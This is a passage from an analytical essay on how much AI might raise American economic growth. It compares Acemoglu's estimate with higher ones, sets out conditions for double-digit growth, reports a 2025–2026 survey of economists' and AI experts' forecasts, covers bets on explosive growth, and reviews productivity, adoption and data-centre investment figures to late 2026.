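| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year, in points | 0.07 | 0.68 | about 10 |

Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect (0.20), the share of those worth automating (0.23), the cost saving (0.27) and labour's share (0.535). The result is 0.0066, which adds 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years. Aghion and Bunel's inputs give 0.68 points. Substituting their inputs successively, raising the share of tasks that AI can affect to 60 percent brings the gain to 0.20 points, and raising the share worth automating to 50 percent brings it to 0.43. Their larger cost saving raises it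 to 0.64, and their figure for labour's share adds the remaining 0.04. With their other inputs unchanged, 73 percent of the affected tasks would have to be worth automating for the gain to reach a full point a year.

The gap between 0.07 points and about 1 point comes mostly from how much work AI can do and how much of that work is worth automating. MIT Stone Center also converts the gains in Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios into yearly rates of 0.12 points in the modest scenario, 0.51 in the middle one and 2.10 in the extreme one.

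The cost saving limits how much growth the formula can predict. If AI could affect every task in the economy and all of them were worth automating, Aghion and Bunel's cost saving of 40 percent would raise TFP by 23 percent over ten years, or 2.1 percent a year. Faster growth would need much cheaper machines or extra investment. The formula leaves out extra investment and any effect of AI on research.

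Critics usually object that Acemoglu's inputs describe a limited technology. That is a fair objection to a forecast that runs well into the 2030s, and he partly concedes it. In a comment for the Kent Clark Center's *AI and growth*, a survey of economists, he wrote of "huge uncertainty" and said that future capabilities could be much better, but that complex organisations would need time to adopt them. His 20 percent does not look especially low for the present, since Korinek and colleagues, using a different definition, estimate that AI could affect 14 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026. His estimate of 0.07 points is reasonable if AI improves little and spreads slowly, but it is almost no help in predicting the effect of AI that can do most jobs.

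### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas avoid this dispute by assuming that AI will be extremely capable. In their September 2026 essay, they say the explosion in capabilities is already happening and doubt only that it will soon produce double-digit growth. They list five conditions that must all hold for growth to reach 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years.

Growth could stay below 5 percent if automation spreads slowly across the economy. Software firms can adopt AI in months, but they account for a small part of GDP. American factories took about forty years to get the main gains from electricity. Jones's slides give the example of self-driving cars, which are still being introduced more than twenty years after the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for them in 2005. AI might spread faster because much of it needs no new wiring or buildings, but that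 advantage is smallest in construction, care and other physical work.

Growth could also stay below 5 percent if people spend only a small share of their money on the goods that AI makes cheap. Suppose automated goods make up 30 percent of spending and their output grows by 30 percent a year, while everything else grows by 2 percent. Total growth is then 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 2, or 10.4 percent. If falling prices reduce the automated goods' share of spending to 10 percent, total growth drops to 4.8 percent, even though no industry has slowed down.

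This has already happened in farming and manufacturing. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, note that industries with fast productivity growth often make up a falling share of GDP, while slow ones make up a rising share. For AI, Moll and Imas expect money to flow towards messy jobs that are hard to automate, scarce physical inputs, and services that people value because a person provides them. AI cannot make more land, for example, so cheaper software could leave people with more money to bid up rents. Of the five conditions, this one has the most historical evidence against it.

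Weak demand or too little investment could also hold growth back. Ghosts of Electricity's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argues that full automation would ruin a mass market because workers are also the customers. This is a real danger during a fast transition, but income that no longer goes to workers goes to the owners of machines, and total demand falls only if they neither spend nor invest it. Finding enough investment may be harder than finding enough customers. In the earlier example of an economy that automates 2 percent of its tasks a year, growth of 5 percent required investing 36 percent of GDP.

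The fourth condition is that AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value. Jones argues that weak links make such harm more likely to come early. AI has to strengthen nearly every link before growth speeds up, but an attacker has to break only one, such as the financial system. But a single attack would have to be enormous to lower the ten-year average much. If it permanently destroyed a tenth of output, growth would be about 1 point a year lower over the decade. If output recovered within a year or two, the average would hardly change. Repeated attacks could do more damage by making firms afraid to connect AI to anything important.

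Finally, AI must make technology improve much faster by automating research. Research also has weak links, such as drug trials, that limit the gains from automating other tasks. A decade of 5 percent growth could require 5.6 times as much research effort. If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5, AI would have to make 82 percent of those tasks free to supply that effort, or 58 percent if all the researchers and equipment moved to the remaining tasks. Software research might reach that level of automation soon, but medicine and materials science are much further away.

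Moll and Imas say the uncertainty around their baseline of 4 to 5 percent is enormous and "we are not making a forecast", though they have bet money against growth above 15 percent.

Growth of 5 percent does not require all five conditions. Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario reaches it with almost no help from automated research, and a moderate fall in spending on automated goods would slow growth without stopping it. Reaching 5 percent would be much harder without fast adoption and high investment. The essay is therefore a weak case against 5 percent growth, which its own baseline only just misses, though its case against 10 percent is strong.

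### If machines could do the remaining work

Bayesian Investor accepts most of Jones's reasoning but rejects his timing. The post mainly argues that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. It predicts that robots will match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, and that growth will then reach at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti also find that growth explodes in their model once machines can do every task, but they expect people to keep some tasks for decades, including rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

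The evidence for such an early date is thin. Bayesian Investor relies mainly on tests of cognitive work, including METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, and assumes that physical work will follow the same trend. He describes the remaining problems with robots as ordinary hardware engineering. That may be correct, but engineers needed decades of such work to make tractors useful for most farm work. He also concedes that other limits, such as energy, would remain after 2030.

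Other replies say that growth could explode long before machines can do everything. *AI and explosive growth redux*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that growth in the group's GATE model can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Such growth is possible even with weak links. At an elasticity of 0.5, making 30 percent of tasks free doubles output if all the displaced workers and equipment move to other tasks. If output doubles over four years, it grows about 19 percent a year. The result therefore depends on extremely fast automation, and growth would slow again unless AI kept taking over new tasks.

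World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives an even lower threshold of 13 percent of tasks, largely because automating research on computer hardware has about ten times the effect of automating the production of ordinary goods. But the calculation sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, which rules out weak links. It shows how strong the feedback from research could be without bottlenecks, so it isn't evidence that the bottlenecks are weak.

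Coey (2026) says in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that weak links largely explain why AI researchers expect so much more growth than economists do. The two groups could narrow their disagreement by watching how fast physical work is automated. About 38 percent of American workers, or roughly 60 million people, work outside cognitive jobs. Even if a robot as capable as a person went on sale in 2030, replacing them within ten years would take about 6 million robots a year, or perhaps 2 or 3 million if each robot worked two or three shifts a day.

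## What forecasters expect and what the data show by late 2026

Economists expect much less growth from AI than many of the people who build it do, even when told to assume that AI will outperform people at most work. The best evidence comes from a survey run from October 2025 to February 2026 and reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). It collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The AI experts work at AI companies, think tanks and research institutions. Superforecasters are people who have predicted world events unusually well in forecasting tournaments.

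### Three scenarios for AI in 2030

Each respondent forecast American GDP growth and other measures, first with no assumption about AI and then under each of three scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

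An ability counted toward a scenario only if AI was as cheap and reliable at it as a person. The scenarios covered only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how quickly firms would use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent.

The survey took about eight hours to complete, and the researchers paid experts 100 dollars an hour. Even so, only 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted finished it, and 121 of those met the criteria for the final sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to underrepresented groups. Weighting cannot correct for everything, though, and economists willing to spend a working day on a survey about AI may think differently about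 it from those who aren't.

The table gives each group's median forecast of total GDP growth, in percent per year.

| | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI | 80% interval for 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 2.3 to 9.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
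| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.5 to 7.1 |

The population will probably be growing by only 0.1 percent a year in the late 2040s, so the economists' median forecast of 3.5 percent growth is about 3.4 percent per person. That is roughly one percentage point faster than in the 1920–1970 wave. The AI experts' median of 5.3 percent is 5.2 percent per person, and it is the only median in the table that exceeds the 5 percent threshold. That forecast is for the late 2040s and applies only if AI progresses rapidly by 2030.

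In their written answers, economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption as a reason machines that outperform people at most tasks would add so little to growth. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, some also cited trade wars, ageing, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to bring major scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

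Under rapid progress, the economists' median forecast is that output per hour will grow by 4.0 percent a year in the late 2040s. They also expect the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050. That fall would lower output growth by about half a point a year, which explains most of the difference between 4.0 percent and 3.4 percent. They forecast growth in total factor productivity (TFP) of 2.5 percent a year, well above its rate during the wave but below the 3.6 percent that today's economy would need for 5 percent growth.

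Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. Beliefs about AI were also changing at the time. In a separate panel survey in February 2026, respondents gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

### How likely economists think 5 percent growth is

At least three-quarters of the economists surveyed gave total GDP growth above 5 percent in 2025–2029 no more than a 10 percent chance, with no assumption about AI. The respondents were not asked for this probability directly, but each gave a growth rate that they thought had only a 10 percent chance of being exceeded. Three-quarters of the economists put that rate at 5 percent or lower.

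Karger and colleagues also combined the economists' answers into a single distribution. In it, growth in 2025–2029 has a 10 percent chance of exceeding 4.56 percent. Under rapid AI progress, growth has a 25 percent chance of exceeding 4.72 percent and a 10 percent chance of exceeding 6.42 percent.

For GDP per person to grow by 5 percent a year in that period, total GDP would have to grow by about 5.3 percent a year. Interpolating between the published figures puts the probability of this at about 19 percent under rapid progress and about 5 percent overall. Economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, so it accounts for about 2.7 of the 5 percentage points (0.14 × 19). The rest comes from scenarios in which AI progresses more slowly but growth is still that high. Some of this remainder may only reflect the smooth curves the researchers fitted to each person's answers.

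The same method gives a chance of about one in ten for 2045–2049. These are rough estimates for five-year averages, and a full decade above 5 percent would be harder to reach. The survey has no forecasts for the 2030s, when many AI developers expect growth to rise sharply.

### Whether the disagreement is about AI or economics

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025), a compendium of published forecasts, concludes that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. Their method amounts to picking a scenario at random, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's forecast for that scenario. The results vary for four reasons, and they calculated how much each contributes to the total variance, a standard measure of spread.

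| Why forecasts of GDP growth for 2025–2029 vary | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure what growth would be in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Economists disagree about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Economists disagree about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement between economists accounts for 16.4 percent of the variance, and nearly all of it concerns what AI would do to growth. But each economist's own uncertainty matters far more. Under rapid AI progress, the median economist's 80 percent interval for 2025–2029 runs from 1.2 to 5.5 percent, a range of 4.3 percentage points. The median forecasts for slow and rapid progress are only 1.3 points apart.

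The calculation probably understates disagreement about AI itself. Respondents gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for growth overall, so the researchers had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios. If one economist expects slow progress and another moderate progress, the resulting difference in their growth forecasts counts as a disagreement about economics. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so two people could imagine very different machines. Karger and colleagues accept that such differences could affect their result, but they think the effect is small because the written answers describe broadly similar technology.

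Cunningham's conclusion could still hold for the wider debate, because his compendium covers a much broader range of views than a survey of economists. But the survey does show that better AI alone would not lead economists to forecast 5 percent growth. When they assume the rapid scenario, their median forecast for 2025–2029 rises from 2.5 to only 3.3 percent.

### Official projections and the claims of AI developers

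Official forecasters expect even less growth than the economists in the survey. Karger and colleagues compare nine forecasts for 2025–2029 from governments, international bodies and private firms, including the Federal Reserve, the International Monetary Fund and Goldman Sachs. Eight are between 1.9 and 2.1 percent a year, and the ninth, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, is 2.8 percent. Only two forecasts extend to the late 2040s, and they are lower, at 1.3 and 1.6 percent. Subtracting population growth from a typical official forecast leaves near-term growth of about 1.7 percent per person, slower than the recent pace.

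Cunningham lists larger effects from researchers who studied AI specifically. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. Cunningham puts a 2023 estimate by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek at 2.8 points. Added to growth of 2 percent per person, these would give 3.5 and 4.8 percent.

Dario Amodei's forecast of 10 to 15 percent is far above all of these. He went higher in his January 2026 essay, calling sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent plausible once AI speeds up science, according to Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*. That month he also said AI could bring very high growth and very high unemployment together, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth*. Moll and Imas quote Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advising people to plan for "economic doublings"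 in the 2030s. They read this as growth of 100 percent a year, but Douglas does not say in the quoted passage how long a doubling would take. Two doublings over the decade would require growth of about 15 percent a year.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has forecast less growth. In *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (Cowen 2025), he gave 3 percent as his pessimistic case and 5 percent as his optimistic case. He was speaking in March 2025, so his view may have changed.

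In *Dario Amodei*, an interview with Patel, Amodei gave a 90 percent chance that AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He accepts that adoption takes time, because large companies have to check security and legal compliance and retrain their staff, but he expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology. His main evidence is Anthropic's revenue, which reached about $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 to $10 billion in 2025.

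Tenfold growth every year would take that revenue to around 10 trillion dollars in 2028, nearly a third of American GDP. Amodei agrees that such growth cannot continue forever. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, reports a run rate of more than 65 billion dollars by the end of July. The rise of about 55 billion dollars since 2025 is unusually large for one company, but it equals less than 0.2 percent of American GDP. Some of it comes from other countries, and some replaces money that customers used to spend on other software or on staff. Fast revenue growth is good evidence of demand for AI, but a company this small relative to the economy can grow tenfold without much effect on national output.

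The research organisation RAND simulated the larger change that Amodei describes by comparing an economy in which AI only assists people with one in which AI can replace them completely. Full replacement added an average of 3.8 percentage points a year to GDP growth, but the median gain was only 2.6 points, because a minority of simulations with very fast growth raised the average. If growth per person were 2 percent with assistive AI, the average gain would raise it to 5.8 percent, above the 5 percent threshold, while the median gain would raise it to 4.6 percent, below the threshold. RAND regards the gains as an upper bound, because it assumes that developers manage to make such AI safe and put it to use.

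### The bet on 15 percent growth in one year

Most of the developers' statements are hard to check because they lack a date, a probability or both. In August 2026 Benjamin Moll and four other people agreed on both for a bet, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill staked 10,000 dollars on very fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked 25,000 each on the same side. Moll staked 40,000 dollars against them, and Andrew Ho staked 200,000.

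The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Measuring from that peak excludes recoveries. An economy that lost 14 percent of its output and regained it within a year would grow by 16 percent but only return to its old peak. Only human beings count as people, even if official statistics some day include AI systems.

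The odds show how likely each side thinks fast growth is. Let *p* be its probability. The fast-growth side stands to win 240,000 dollars and to lose 60,000, so it breaks even when:

*p* × 240,000 = (1 − *p*) × 60,000

*p* = 60,000/300,000 = 20 percent

If both sides care only about the money, MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen think the chance is above 20 percent, while Moll and Ho think it is lower. The break-even probability may be higher for the fast-growth side, because an extra dollar would matter less to them if rapid growth had already made them richer. If a dollar were then worth two-thirds as much to them, they would break even at 27 percent. This applies less to MacAskill, since his winnings would go to charity.

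The bet's odds are a poor guide to the chance of sustained growth above 5 percent, and set neither an upper nor a lower limit on it. The fast-growth side could win with one year of 15 percent growth and nine years of 2 percent, which would average only 3.2 percent. It could also lose if growth were 6 or 7 percent every year, because no single year would reach 15 percent.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett had already made two bets on a bolder claim, that world output will rise by 30 percent in a single year before 2043. According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, he staked 1,000 dollars against 4,000 from Ted Sanders and 500 against 2,000 from the economist Bryan Caplan. Barnett also wins the bet with Sanders if world energy use rises by 30 percent in a year. The odds again imply a break-even probability of 20 percent, but these stakes are in shares of large American companies because,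 Caplan explains, 2,000 dollars in cash would be trivial in a world that had grown as fast as Barnett expects.

Barnett argues that people can build computers and copy software much faster than they can raise children. Caplan replies that builders sometimes have to wait ten years for permits, and he doubts that any AI could persuade regulators to hurry. Such delays are a serious obstacle to building power stations and factories, but much less of an obstacle to spreading software. Caplan also asks how world output could more than double in a year, which is far more than the 30 percent Barnett needs.

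### Where Brynjolfsson's bet with Gordon stands

The bet between Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon has a much lower bar, growth of more than 1.8 percent a year in business output per hour over the 2020s. Karger and colleagues give average growth in output per hour of 1.94 percent a year over the five years to 2025. Their measure may not match the bet's exactly, but it puts Brynjolfsson narrowly ahead at about the halfway point. To average 1.8 percent over the decade, output per hour would then have to grow by:

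(10 × 1.8 − 5 × 1.94)/5 = 1.66 percent a year

The economists in the survey expect growth of 2.0 percent a year for 2025–2029, which would be enough for Brynjolfsson to win the bet. Their median forecast is the same if AI progress is slow, so they expect him to win even without much help from AI.

### Growth and productivity so far

Despite the strong third quarter of 2026, the latest figures look like those of an ordinary good period for the American economy. The table compares recent growth with the 1920–1970 wave and with the rates needed for 5 percent growth per person. The required growth in output per hour assumes that hours per person fall as they did during the wave. The series are not all built the same way, so small differences between the columns mean little.

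| Percent per year | 1920–1970 wave | Latest figures | Needed for 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per person | 2.46 | about 2 (year to third quarter of 2026) | 5 |
| Output per hour | 2.82 | 1.94 (five years to 2025) | 5.4 |
| TFP | 1.89 | 0.97 (five years to 2025) | 3.6 |

Total factor productivity has been growing at about half its rate during the 1920–1970 wave, and would have to grow nearly four times as fast as it does now to support 5 percent growth per person. Growth in output per hour has picked up recently, but the Federal Reserve economists Carollo and colleagues trace most of the pickup to causes that predate generative AI, and find that AI has had only small effects on productivity so far. They still think large and lasting effects are likely, because AI appears to have all the features of a general-purpose technology.

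### How many firms use AI, and for how much of their work

American firms are adopting AI quickly, but Carollo and colleagues find that most use it only lightly or not at all. The share of firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). A firm can count as a user even if only one employee drafts letters with a chatbot.

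The share of working hours in which people use AI is a better guide. If the gain per hour stays the same, AI's contribution to growth in output per hour is roughly:

yearly rise in the share of hours with AI × gain in each of those hours

Karger and colleagues estimate that people used AI in 3.35 percent of work hours in 2024. The economists in their survey expect that share to reach 10.1 percent in 2030, or 24.2 percent if AI progress is rapid. If AI makes people 50 percent more productive during those hours, the rise to 10.1 percent would add nearly 0.6 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, and the rise to 24.2 percent about 1.7 points. With the same productivity gain, the share would have to rise by 6 percentage points every year to add 3 points to annual growth, enough to lift it from 2 to 5 percent. These figures exclude any extra investment that AI may bring and any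 work that AI does without a person.

The same formula shows why fast adoption by firms can have little visible effect on output per hour. A rise from 18 to 22 percent of firms in eight months is equivalent to 6 percentage points a year. If each new firm used AI in a tenth of its working hours, the share of all working hours with AI help would rise by only 0.6 points a year, adding 0.3 points to annual growth in output per hour.

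Anthropic's estimate is more optimistic. *AI Could Double US Economic Growth*, by Bui, reports that the company's researchers studied 100,000 conversations with its Claude model and found that Claude cut the time for a task by 80 percent on average. They estimated that this could add 1.8 percent a year to American labour productivity over ten years. People mostly bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, so the saving on other work is probably smaller. Even if the estimate were right, growth per person would reach only about 3.8 percent.

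### The boom in data centres

Investment is the part of the AI economy that already shows up clearly in national figures. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about 725 billion dollars on buildings and equipment in 2026, up from 410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Much of this is for data centres. The 315 billion dollar increase is about 1 percent of American GDP, so it could add up to a percentage point to growth in demand for one year.

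The effect on real GDP is smaller. The companies build some data centres abroad and import many of the chips. Higher prices also account for part of the spending. Carollo and colleagues report that the boom has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to raise overall inflation.

This boost also lasts only while spending keeps rising. If the four companies spent 725 billion dollars again in 2027, their investment would add nothing to that year's growth. Once spending levels off, AI has to raise growth through what the data centres produce. Investment would also have to spread far beyond these companies. In the earlier example of an economy that automates 2 percent of its tasks a year, growth of 5 percent required total investment of 36 percent of GDP, compared with about a quarter now, a gap of more than 3 trillion dollars a year.

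### What early figures can tell us about later growth

The lack of a visible productivity boom rules out some claims about the present. Growth in output per hour varies a good deal from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose the typical variation, its standard deviation, is 1.5 percentage points. Averaging over more years reduces this noise, and by a common statistical rule a change in the growth rate stands out once it is twice the noise that remains. The number of years needed is:

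(2 × 1.5/size of the change)²

A change of 3 percentage points in annual growth would stand out after about one year, a 1-point change after nine, and a 0.3-point change after a hundred. Economists would almost certainly have noticed if AI were already adding 3 points to annual American growth, but they could not yet see an extra 0.3 points in national figures.

Studies of particular workers can find smaller effects, but their causes are hard to establish. Karger and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and two co-authors, who found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell 13 percent in the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to other jobs. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline, but it was not strongly linked to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI. If AI were the main cause, the decline would probably be larger in firms that use it.

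Present figures are much weaker evidence about the 2030s. At the start of the twentieth century, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factory power, and their largest effect on productivity was still two decades away. A slow start is therefore compatible with a large effect later, but equally with a small one, since technologies that never mattered much also started slowly. The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios for 2030 all begin from the same estimates for mid-2026, so today's data fit the modest scenario as well as the extreme one.

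Those scenarios soon diverge. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two will show how fast AI improves and spreads, and how much it raises productivity where firms use it. Anthropic's economists warn that other economic shocks could hide the early signs. For example, a collapse in data-centre building could lower GDP growth just as firms were learning to use AI well, and a continued boom could raise growth while firms were still struggling to use it.
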